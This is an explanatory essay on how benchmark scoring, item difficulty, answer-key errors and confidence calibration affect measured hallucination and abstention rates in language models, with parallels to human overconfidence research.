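# Does item difficulty distort how we measure a model's knowledge of its own ignorance?

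## How a model's knowledge of its own ignorance is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer factual questions from what they learned in training, which always leaves gaps. Researchers study both how much a model knows and whether it can recognize what it doesn't know. To test the second, they usually give the model a fixed list of questions, called items, and examine how it responds to the ones it can't answer correctly. Comparing two models this way is hard because the stronger model fails on fewer items and on different ones.

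*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains the grading of SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions. A language model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, wrong or abstained. The paper's example asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. If one model names Virgil van Dijk and another says it doesn't know, neither is correct, but only the first has told the user something false. The grader marks the first reply wrong and the second as an abstention. Telling the user to look up the answer online also counts as an abstention. Any reply that contradicts the reference answer is marked wrong, even if it is hedged. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a knowledge test from the firm Artificial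 Analysis, adds a grade for partly correct replies, such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8, and counts them among the replies that were not correct.

### Five scores from one table

Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 items, answers 500 correctly, answers 200 incorrectly and abstains on 300. Those three counts yield at least five scores.

| Score | Calculation | Result | Question behind it |
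|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 500 / 1,000 | 50% | How much of the test does the model get right? |
| Total error rate | 200 / 1,000 | 20% | How often does a user who asks get a false answer? |
| Attempted accuracy | 500 / (500 + 200) | 71% | When the model answers, how often is it right? |
| Failure-conditioned error rate | 200 / (200 + 300) | 40% | When the model does not give the right answer, how often does it give a wrong one? |
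| Net score | 100 × (500 − 200) / 1,000 | +30 | By how much do right answers outnumber wrong ones? |

The failure-conditioned error rate comes closest to measuring self-knowledge, since it leaves out the 500 items the model got right. But it treats all 300 abstentions as items the model didn't know, and the model might have answered some of them correctly if it had been made to answer. Suppose the same model starts abstaining on 100 of the items it used to answer correctly. Its failure-conditioned error rate falls from 40% to 33% (200 out of 600), so its score improves even though it has become less useful and no better at spotting its own mistakes.

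The choice of score can decide which of two real models looks better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of items correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but these figures give it a failure-conditioned error rate of 99%, compared with 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

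The name "hallucination rate" can also mislead leaderboard readers, because people use it for three different fractions. OpenAI and *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) use it for the total error rate. Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses it for the failure-conditioned error rate. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses it for wrong answers divided by attempted answers. Under these definitions, the invented model above would have a hallucination rate of 20%, 40% and 29%, respectively.

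The scoring rule also affects whether a model does better by answering or abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and an abstention earns nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average. The model should therefore answer when its confidence p is above k/(1 + k), which is called the best answering threshold. Accuracy has k = 0, so any guess is worth making. The net score has k = 1 and a threshold of 50%. With k = 9 the threshold rises to 90%, and Wei and colleagues note that none of the models they tested was right on 90% of its attempts.

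SimpleQA's headline figure is an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a later revision of the test, also uses it. The F-score equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the total number of items plus the number attempted. A guess therefore raises the F-score on average whenever its chance of being correct is more than half the current F-score. For example, a model with an F-score of 30% gains on average from answering items on which it has only a 16% chance of being correct. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing, and propose the penalty k as the remedy.

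### Calibration and resolution

All of these scores record only whether the model answered. To measure how confident it was, researchers can ask it to state a percentage, read off the probability it assigned to the words of its answer, or ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back. These methods do not always agree, and stated confidence is especially sensitive to how the model is asked for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a decision to answer or pass under a stated penalty. Rank correlations between the three formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

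Given a confidence for each answer, a model has good calibration if its confidence matches its success rate: of the answers it gives at 75% confidence, 75% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

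ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n the number of answers in all. Overconfidence is simpler. It is average confidence minus average accuracy over the whole test, and it keeps its sign, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a model is 70% confident on 50 hard items and gets half of them right, and 80% confident on 50 easy items and gets them all right. Its overconfidence is zero, while its expected calibration error is 0.20. (People often err in just this pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.)

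Neither number measures resolution, which is whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Some authors call it discrimination, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the psychologists' term, metacognitive sensitivity. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

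A model can have perfect calibration with no resolution, or perfect resolution with poor calibration. Suppose two models each answer 100 items and get 60 right. Model A states 60% confidence every time. Model B states 90% on every answer that turns out right and 80% on every answer that turns out wrong. Model B's figures come from an example in Fleming and Lau's *How to measure metacognition* (2014) about a person taking a general-knowledge quiz.

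| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on its 60 right answers | 60% | 90% |
| Confidence on its 40 wrong answers | 60% | 80% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 26 points |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.38 |
| AUROC (resolution) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.240 | 0.262 |

Model A has perfect calibration but no resolution. Model B has terrible calibration, but someone who knew how its confidence relates to its accuracy could identify every mistake it makes. The last row gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which reflects both calibration and resolution. Model A scores slightly better, so a combined score can hide how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which is the ability that matters for abstaining.

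Resolution matters because a model abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold. If Model B answers only above 85% confidence, it abstains only on its 40 mistakes, and its failure-conditioned error rate is 0%. If the threshold is 75%, it answers everything and the rate is 100%, though its knowledge and resolution are the same. Model A answers either all the items or none of them at any threshold. Model B is also easier to repair, since relabelling 90% as 100% and 80% as 0% would fix its calibration, while no relabelling helps Model A. Grimbly (2026) notes more generally in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* that any adjustment that keeps the order of the confidence values leaves the AUROC unchanged.

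Something close to Model A occurs in practice. Ghosh and colleagues tested models on 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right. Expected calibration error was 0.037 for stated confidence and 0.070 for agreement among repeated answers, so stated confidence was better by that measure. But agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score. Stated confidence had a low calibration error because it stayed near the models' average success rate, just as a forecaster can get one by predicting the climate average every day.

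### Ability and item difficulty

So far the items have been interchangeable. In a real test some are much harder than others, and psychologists and educational testers have a body of methods for this, item response theory, which AI researchers have borrowed by treating each model as a test-taker. Its simplest form is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It places test-takers and items on one scale and makes the chance of success depend only on the distance between them:

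P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A language model with ability 1 has a 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%, chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0. On an item of difficulty 3, its chance is 1/(1 + exp(2)), or 12%. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%, and each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The formula does not account for abstentions, so a clean estimate of a model's chance of success requires a forced-answer run, in which the model must answer every item.

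The Rasch model assumes that success climbs equally steeply with ability on every item. The two-parameter model drops that assumption and gives each item a slope, a:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

With a slope of 2, a language model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and a model one unit below it succeeds 12% of the time. With a slope of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item is much less useful for telling stronger models from weaker ones. (Test theorists call the slope "discrimination", which is unrelated to the resolution of a model's confidence.) The extra parameter seems to be needed. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which treats a safe reply to a prompt as a correct answer, slopes varied about tenfold within each of the eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected equal slopes on all of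 them. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses the two-parameter model to score language models by ability instead of accuracy. A three-parameter version for multiple-choice tests adds a minimum success rate to account for lucky guesses.

Researchers estimate the difficulty in these formulas from the successes and failures of a particular group of test-takers, and another group may rank the questions differently. Grimbly, for instance, scores the difficulty of English exam questions by the error rate of up to 5,226 openly available language models. SimpleQA kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's own models was wrong, which selects for questions that are hard for those models in particular. Questions that are hard for models may also not be hard for people. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) gave the same cognitive tasks to children and to models that read images as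 well as text. Within a task, the items that were hard for the children were only slightly more likely to be hard for the models. For example, people did relatively better on addition, and models on fractions.

A single order of difficulty is an approximation, even among language models. The Rasch and two-parameter models both imply that the more able of two language models has the better chance on every item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two 70-billion-parameter models whose totals on a reasoning test differ by seven correct answers out of 5,761. One is better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction, so two models with nearly the same accuracy can fail on different items.

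### Two models, two sets of failures

Models that differ in ability fail on different mixes of easy and hard items. Suppose two models with abilities 1 and 3 take a test in a forced-answer run, with 500 items of difficulty 0 and 500 of difficulty 3. Under the Rasch model, the weaker model is expected to fail about 134 easy items and 440 hard ones, and the stronger model about 24 easy items and 250 hard ones. Easy items therefore make up 23% of the weaker model's failures and 9% of the stronger model's.

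If both models can abstain and we compute a failure-conditioned error rate for each, the two rates describe behaviour on different sets of questions, even though the formula and the test are the same. The stronger model's set is smaller and has a different mix of questions. A gap between the rates could therefore come from a difference in self-knowledge or from the difference in questions, and we cannot tell which from the rates alone.

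## What theory predicts as ability rises

Models that judge their own knowledge equally well and differ only in ability can still get different scores because of the questions alone. Whether they do depends on what "not knowing" means. If a model either has a fact or lacks it completely, the failure-conditioned error rate is the same for strong and weak models. If knowledge comes in degrees, the rate can climb from 7% to 86% as ability rises.

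### All-or-none knowledge

Suppose a model knows some of the items on a test and has no information about the rest. It answers all the items it knows correctly. On the unknown items it guesses a share g of the time and otherwise abstains, and a share l of its guesses turn out right by luck. With U unknown items, it gives U × g × (1 − l) wrong answers. The replies that were not correct number U × (1 − gl), because only the lucky guesses drop out. When we divide the first number by the second, U cancels:

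failure-conditioned error rate = g(1 − l) / (1 − gl)

The formula for the failure-conditioned error rate does not include the number of items the model knows. Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 items, and both guess on 40% of the items they don't know and get 5% of those guesses right. One knows 300 items, so it gives 266 wrong answers and abstains 420 times. The other knows 800, so it gives 76 wrong answers and abstains 120 times. Both have a failure-conditioned error rate of 39%. But their total error rates are 27% and 8%, and their attempted accuracies are 54% and 91%, so those two scores would make the more capable model look more honest even though both models treat unknown items the same way.

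This picture fits what OpenAI calls arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. A model that never learned someone's birthday can't work it out from other facts, and a random guess is right about once in 365 tries. Luck is therefore close to zero, and the rate is about g.

Obscure facts in general may behave similarly. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking each model about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of the answers were right, unknown if fewer than 25% were, and weak in between. In Arabic, 12.9% of the facts were known to Gemma 4 31B, 83.1% were unknown and only 4% were weak. Some of the weak labels are also noise. When the researchers repeated the measurement on about 5,000 facts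 with the smaller Gemma 4 12B, 99% of the unknown labels and 93% of the known labels stayed the same, compared with 60% of the weak ones.

That is good evidence for a sharp divide, but a model that has partly learned a fact may give the same wrong answer eight times in a row, and this method would count the fact as unknown. Aijaz and colleagues also deliberately chose obscure facts, and a test of moderately familiar ones might show a much larger share between known and unknown.

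Even with all-or-none knowledge, the comparison is fair only if g stays the same whichever items remain unknown. Aijaz and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B admitted not knowing on 51.5% of its unknown facts in Arabic and 5.0% in English. With almost no lucky guesses, its failure-conditioned error rate is roughly 49% in Arabic and 95% in English. If a stronger model learns most of the Arabic facts it was missing but none of the English ones, its overall error rate will rise even though its behaviour in each language is unchanged.

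### Graded knowledge

A model often has partial information. It may have narrowed the winner of a prize down to two chemists, or have a date that is probably right. The Rasch model describes this case, since its chance of success falls gradually as items get harder.

Suppose item difficulty follows a standard normal distribution, so that about two thirds of the items lie between −1 and 1. Every model knows its own chances perfectly, so its confidence on each item equals its chance of success. (This is a stronger condition than calibration; Model A in the earlier example was calibrated too.) Every model answers when its chance of success exceeds 50%, which is the best policy under the net score. In the Rasch model, this happens exactly when the item's difficulty is below the model's ability.

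Write θ for ability, b for difficulty, φ for the normal density and Φ for its cumulative distribution. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are then:

wrong = ∫ φ(b) / (1 + exp(θ − b)) db, taken over all b below θ

abstained = 1 − Φ(θ)

At ability 0, for example, the model answers half the items. It gets 33.7% of the whole test right and 16.3% wrong, so its failure-conditioned error rate is 16.3 / (16.3 + 50), or 25%. The same calculation for four abilities gives these scores:

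| Ability | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10% | 34% | 64% | 84% |
| Abstentions | 84% | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| Total error rate | 6% | 16% | 20% | 14% |
| Attempted accuracy | 62% | 67% | 76% | 85% |
| Failure-conditioned error rate | 7% | 25% | 56% | 86% |

All four models have perfect self-knowledge and follow the same policy, yet someone who read the bottom row as a measure of honesty would conclude that the weakest model is very honest and the strongest bluffs nearly every time it doesn't know. Attempted accuracy improves with ability. The total error rate rises at first because the model attempts more items, then falls because it has fewer left to get wrong.

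### Why the rate rises: near misses

Stronger models fail harder items, but those items are easier relative to the models' ability, so being left with only the hardest questions doesn't explain the bottom row. In a forced-answer run, the average difficulty of failed items rises from 0.26 at ability −1 to 0.74 at ability 2. The weakest model's average failure is therefore 1.26 units above its ability, while the strongest model's is 1.26 units below.

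So a strong model fails mostly on items it had good reason to attempt. Call a failure a near miss if the model had a better than even chance of getting the item right. Near misses make up 9% of failures at ability −1, 33% at 0, 67% at 1 and 91% at 2. A model that answers only when its chance is better than even will answer every near miss wrongly and abstain on every other failure. A weak model's failures are mostly on items far too hard for it, where abstaining is the obvious choice.

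As ability grows further, the rate approaches 100%. The share of wrong answers shrinks roughly like exp(½ − θ), while the share of abstentions is always below ½ exp(−θ²/2), which shrinks much faster. At ability 3, the model answers about 7% of the items incorrectly and abstains on 0.1%, so its rate is 98%. Almost no items are hard enough to make it abstain, but it still gets some of the many items it rightly attempts wrong.

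Statisticians met the same problem in studies of discrimination, where they call it infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, consider a judge who detains every defendant whose risk of reoffending exceeds a fixed threshold. If the distribution of risk differs between two groups, the share of defendants who would not reoffend but are detained will also differ, even though the judge holds everyone to the same standard. That standard shows in the decisions about defendants close to the threshold, whereas the error rates also average over defendants far from it.

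A judge detaining someone corresponds to a model answering a question, and a person who would reoffend corresponds to an answer that would be right. The false positive rate, meaning the share of harmless people the judge detains, becomes the share of forced-run failures on which a model answers, which is 9%, 33%, 67% and 91% above. Corbett-Davies and Goel also find that at a fixed threshold, precision and the false positive rate both rise with the overall rate of reoffending, and that the false positive rate is especially sensitive to it. Attempted accuracy corresponds to precision, and in the table it too rises more slowly than the failure-conditioned error rate.

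Error rates can even suggest bias against the wrong group. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) constructs a case in which police search blue drivers when the chance of finding something illegal exceeds 25%, and red drivers when it exceeds 30%. The lower threshold is harsher on blue drivers, yet the usual statistics suggest discrimination against red drivers, because guilty and innocent drivers are easier to tell apart in the blue group. The paper proposes estimating the thresholds directly.

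### Sharper separation pulls the other way

Telling items apart more easily is also the main effect that could keep the failure-conditioned error rate down as models improve. So far each item has had a slope of 1. With a slope of 3, fewer items are close to a coin flip, so fewer answers that were worth giving turn out wrong. At ability 1, raising the slope from 1 to 3 lowers the total error rate from 20% to 7% and the failure-conditioned error rate from 56% to 31%.

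If every model has the steeper slope, the rate still rises with ability: 4%, 14%, 31% and 54% for the four abilities. To cancel the rise, the stronger model would need a steeper slope than the weaker one. Going from ability 0 to ability 1 without leaving the 25% rate would take an increase in slope from 1 to about 4. (The standard two-parameter model does not allow this, because there the slope belongs to the item and is the same for every model.)

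The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models separate known from unknown more sharply. *ListQA* (2026) tests models by asking for lists of facts. The strongest reasoning models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, tended either to do well on an item or to miss it entirely, while most other models scored zero on many items and got a range of partial scores on others. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), a review with its own experiments, reports lower calibration error and higher AUROC for GPT-4 and GPT-4o than for smaller models such as Qwen2.5 7B.

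Aijaz and colleagues found the opposite when they examined models' internal states. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's state just before it answered, whether it knew the fact. The AUROC was 0.953 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.923 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.890 for Gemma 4 31B, so known and unknown facts were harder to separate in the larger models. The study covers only three models from two families, and the classifier may miss information that the model can use. Still, the result means we can't assume a steeper slope. Resolution figures such as these also depend on the questions, so comparisons between studies are weak evidence either way.

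### Wrong answer keys and misleading questions

Near misses can occur only if knowledge comes in degrees, but mistakes in the answer key raise a strong model's measured rate of confident errors even when knowledge is all-or-none. If the key is wrong and the model knows the true answer, the model will give that answer confidently and the grader will mark it wrong.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 items have a wrong key, and two models give answers to all 30 that are marked wrong. These items account for 4% of failures for a model that fails 700 items in total and 14% for one that fails 210. If both models answer wrongly on 40% of their other failures and abstain on the rest, the measured rate of wrong answers among failures is (268 + 30) / 700, or 43%, for the weaker model and (72 + 30) / 210, or 49%, for the stronger one. The gap is larger if the weaker model doesn't know some of the 30 true answers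 and abstains on them. A model that knew every true answer would be marked wrong on exactly those 30 items, so its measured rate would be 100%.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives the general rule:

share of bad keys among failures = share of bad keys in the test × share of bad-key items failed / share of all items failed

A good model fails few items overall but still fails those with a wrong answer key, so these make up a large share of its failures. Guo measured this on ImageNet, a set of photographs whose labels people have checked twice. About 11% of the labels were wrong. ResNet-50, an older classifier, got a quarter of the images wrong, and 28% of those had a wrong label. Of the 3.8% of images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong, 61% had a wrong label. These classifiers could not abstain, but the arithmetic does not depend on that.

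Language benchmarks have the same problem. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) re-examined samples from fifteen older tests on which leading models had very high scores. On most of these tests, wrong answer keys and badly written questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures. The paper checked only items that at least one model got wrong, so it may have missed other faulty items.

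The most extreme figures come from physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt. On three tests drawn from public sources, the physicists attributed only four of 152 failures to the model. They traced the other 148 to a flawed question, a wrong reference answer or a grader that rejected a correct reply, sometimes one algebraically identical to the key. A failure-conditioned error rate computed on those 152 items would have measured almost nothing about the model. The share of such failures could be quite different on a knowledge test, because these questions require calculation more than recall.

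Factual tests are cleaner than that, but they still have flaws. *SimpleQA Verified* first cut the original SimpleQA to 1,218 questions for other reasons. It then removed 101 more while reconciling sources that disagreed, and another 44 while replacing exact numbers with acceptable ranges. Those last two steps raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0% to 58.4%.

Selecting hard questions can increase the share with wrong answer keys. SimpleQA kept questions that OpenAI's models sometimes got wrong, and Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on models from many leading laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough. Guo's results suggest that such filters let through a disproportionate share of questions with wrong keys unless someone checks the answers afterwards.

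Misleading questions work in a similar way. They have an attractive wrong answer, perhaps because a misconception is common in the training text. A model can be confident and wrong on such questions, and as it fills ordinary gaps in its knowledge, they make up more of its remaining errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed the same multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that models agree on wrong answers far more often than by chance, and that more accurate models agree more.

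Most of the shared wrong answers in the Colombian test seem to be real misconceptions. Bad keys could also produce shared wrong answers, since several well-informed models would all give the true answer and be marked wrong. But that can't be the main explanation here, because at least one of the 15 models matched the key on 98.4% of the questions, while the best single model failed 9.5%. A better model can overcome a misconception but not a bad key. If training removes misconceptions as fast as it fills gaps, their share of the failures won't grow.

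### What would weaken or reverse the rise

The graded calculation rests on several assumptions. This table changes one at a time and recomputes the failure-conditioned error rate:

| Ability | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7% | 25% | 56% | 86% |
| Four-option multiple choice | 19% | 49% | 82% | 97% |
| Model overrates its ability by one unit | 35% | 70% | 93% | 99% |
| Answering threshold of 90% | under 1% | under 1% | 1% | 4% |
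| Half the items out of every model's reach | 3% | 10% | 15% | 12% |
| Model abstains at random on 30% of items | 62% | 54% | 41% | 27% |

**Guessing.** The multiple-choice row uses the three-parameter model, which *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) writes as c + (1 − c) × the two-parameter model's chance of success, where c is the success rate from guessing. When c is 25%, a model has a 50% chance on items somewhat harder than its ability, so it attempts more items. This raises the rate at every ability, but the rate still moves in the same direction as ability rises.

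Raising the answering threshold lowers the rate a great deal. A model at ability 1 would need to raise its threshold from 50% to about 66% to have the same 25% rate as a model at ability 0, and a model at ability 2 would need a threshold of about 78%. A developer could cancel the effect of ability by making each new model a little more cautious. Test instructions don't fix the threshold. Jackson and colleagues tell models to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but they don't state a number, so two models can reasonably settle on different thresholds.

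*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use a confidence threshold to decide when to abstain, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions turned into four-option multiple choice. The study first measured GPT-4o's confidence when it had to answer every question, then gave it the option to abstain. As a predictor of abstention, confidence had an effect about ten times as large as question difficulty did. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%, though the instructions warned that some questions might have no correct option, which could have made it more cautious. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers raised or lowered confidence directly by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity, and the abstention rate ranged from 7% to 66.5% as a result.

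Confidence drives abstention, but only loosely. GPT-4o switched gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose. Its accuracy was 64% when it had to answer every question and 69% on the questions it chose to answer. If it had been well calibrated and had answered only when its confidence was at least 77%, it would have been right on at least 77% of the questions it answered.

The last row of the table shows the opposite trend, for a model that abstains at random. Such a model has no self-knowledge, yet its rate falls from 62% to 27% as it becomes more able, because its answers are wrong less often and more of its abstentions are on items it would have got right. Real models are probably somewhere between a sharp threshold and random choice. The closer a model is to random, the less its rate rises with ability, and at some point the rate falls instead. A falling rate therefore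 doesn't prove that self-knowledge has improved.

The calculation also assumes that a model's confidence matches its chance of answering correctly, which isn't true of many models. OpenAI notes that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training but lost some of that calibration during later reinforcement learning. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) trained six models to abstain when their confidence was low. The models still answered 39% of the items wrongly, and on 36% of all items they were wrong with confidence too high for the method to catch the error. In the graded calculation at ability 1, only 4% of the wrong answers come from items on which the model had more than a 90% chance of answering correctly. If most real errors are confident ones, near misses explain less of the error rate than the calculation suggests, and misconceptions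 and overconfidence explain more.

If every model is equally overconfident, all the rates are higher but still rise with ability. If overconfidence shrinks as models improve, the rates can fall instead. For example, a model at ability 0 that overrates itself by one unit has a rate of 70%, while a model at ability 1 with accurate confidence has a rate of 56%. This drop reflects the second model's more accurate confidence but understates the improvement, because a model at ability 0 with accurate confidence would have a rate of 25%.

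At any fixed threshold, the rate rises with ability whenever the distribution of item difficulty is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. The normal distribution, chosen earlier for convenience, meets this condition, as do the uniform and logistic distributions. As ability increases, the threshold moves up the difficulty scale, and in these distributions the items a given distance below it become more numerous relative to the items above it.

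Tests whose item difficulties fall into separate clusters don't qualify. One example is the earlier test, with 500 items of difficulty 0 and 500 of difficulty 3. A model at ability 1 answers the easy items and abstains on the hard ones, which gives it a rate of 21%. At ability 2.5 it does the same but makes fewer mistakes, so its rate is 7%. At ability 3.5 the hard items become worth attempting, so it never abstains and its rate jumps to 100%.

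A test with many items that no model can answer is a more realistic exception. In the row for such a test, the rate rises to 15% and then falls, because the model keeps abstaining on the impossible half while its errors on the other half disappear. The facts that Aijaz and colleagues collected would make a similar test. Each of their five models did not know 67% to 93% of the facts in each language, and even among the most popular tenth, no model knew more than 42%. When Gemma 4 31B didn't know a fact, the smaller Gemma 4 12B didn't know it either 98% of the time, which also fits a single order of difficulty within that family. On a test made of such facts, a stronger model with a sensible threshold could well have the lower rate.

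## Human confidence experiments and the hard-easy effect

People's confidence rises as questions get easier, but by less than their accuracy does, so the same people can be overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one. Psychologists have argued about this hard-easy effect since the 1970s. Most of the calculations so far left it out by assuming that confidence matches the chance of success on every item. In the psychologists' experiments, people who know more and people who know less take the same test, and researchers ask which group has the better idea of its own knowledge. The same comparison causes trouble with language models.

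### Do people who know more judge their knowledge better?

In their 1977 paper *Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?*, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported experiments in which each question had two possible answers. Test-takers had to pick one, with no option to abstain, and then state the probability that it was right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty.

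*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes two nearly impossible tasks. In one, people judged whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a sketch, and got 53% right. In the other, they predicted from a chart whether a share price would be higher or lower three weeks later, and got 47% right. On these tasks confidence had no relation to accuracy. A little knowledge improved both accuracy and calibration. People who studied ten handwriting samples labelled European or American before judging ten new ones got 71% right and were much better calibrated than a group that studied unlabelled samples and got 51% right.

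The researchers then gave a general-knowledge test to 50 psychology graduate students and compared the best and worst students on the easiest and hardest questions. The best students were substantially underconfident on the easy questions, and the worst were substantially overconfident on the hard ones. Mixing easy and hard questions in one test might have caused this, so the researchers also gave a hard test of 50 questions to 48 new people and an easy test of 50 questions to 45 others. Calibration was about the same as on the hard and easy parts of a mixed test.

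Across 16 experiments of this kind, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy was 0.91, so people notice when one test is harder than another. But accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%, so people adjust their confidence less than half as much as they should.

### How random error produces both patterns

Random slips can make one set of answers look overconfident and underconfident at the same time. Suppose a person answers 1,000 easy questions, with a 90% chance of being right on each, and 1,000 hard ones, with a 60% chance. The person senses these chances perfectly but, on a fifth of the questions of each kind, slips and writes down the other number. Of the 1,000 answers marked 90%, 800 are then to easy questions and 200 to hard ones. The person gets 720 + 120 = 840 of them right, which is 84%. The same arithmetic fills in the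 rest of this table:

| How we sort the answers | Group | Average confidence | Right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By stated confidence | Marked 90% | 90% | 84% | +6 points |
| By stated confidence | Marked 60% | 60% | 66% | −6 points |
| By difficulty | Easy questions | 84% | 90% | −6 points |
| By difficulty | Hard questions | 66% | 60% | +6 points |

The person looks overconfident at the top of the scale when we sort answers by stated confidence, but underconfident on the easiest questions when we sort by difficulty. The last two rows show a hard-easy effect. Regression to the mean causes both patterns. Some answers are marked 90% only because the person slipped when reporting their confidence, and such slips on easy questions can only lower the average stated confidence.

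Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used this point to explain a contradiction between two bodies of research. Studies of how people revise their opinions sorted judgments by objective probability and generally found underconfidence, while calibration studies sorted them by stated probability and generally found overconfidence. When Erev and colleagues reanalysed three earlier studies, they found both patterns in the same data, depending on which probability they sorted by.

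Slips don't explain everything, however. Over the whole invented test, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the person isn't overconfident overall. Real test-takers' average confidence is often well above their accuracy. Harvey (1997) similarly objects that those who blame regression seem to use "overconfidence" for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists had set out to explain.

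### Trick questions

The way quiz writers choose questions can also create overconfidence. According to *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991), someone who can't recall an answer relies on a clue. Asked which of two German cities is larger, a person might remember that only one of them has a football team in the top division. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 people, the city with the team was the larger one in 91% of such pairs. A person who had learned this from experience would answer with about 91% confidence, which would be justified if the pairs were chosen at random.

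Quiz writers, however, tend to pick pairs for which the clue fails. If the clue works for only 60% of the pairs in a quiz, the same person will be 31 points overconfident without having misjudged how good the clue usually is. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of asking whether New York or Rome is farther north, to which almost everyone wrongly answers New York.

They tested the idea on 80 students at the University of Konstanz. They randomly drew 25 of the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 people and asked about all 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study.

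| Questions | Right | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of cities | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 points |
| Selected general-knowledge questions | 52.9% | 66.7% | +13.8 points |

After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had answered correctly. On the selected questions they guessed roughly 25 on average, only about one too low, although they were far too confident in their individual answers. On the random pairs their confidence in individual answers was accurate, but they guessed roughly 27, about nine too low. The two estimates were similar, as if the students expected a typical quiz both times. How well they seem to know their own ignorance therefore depends on whether we ask about single answers or the total.

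A second experiment, with 97 students, gave similar results. When the confidence scale started at 50%, overconfidence was 1.8 points on random pairs and 16.4 points on selected questions. When the scale started at 0%, the figures were 3.7 and 14.4 points. The 3.7 is three standard errors above zero, so random sampling removed most of the overconfidence but perhaps not all of it.

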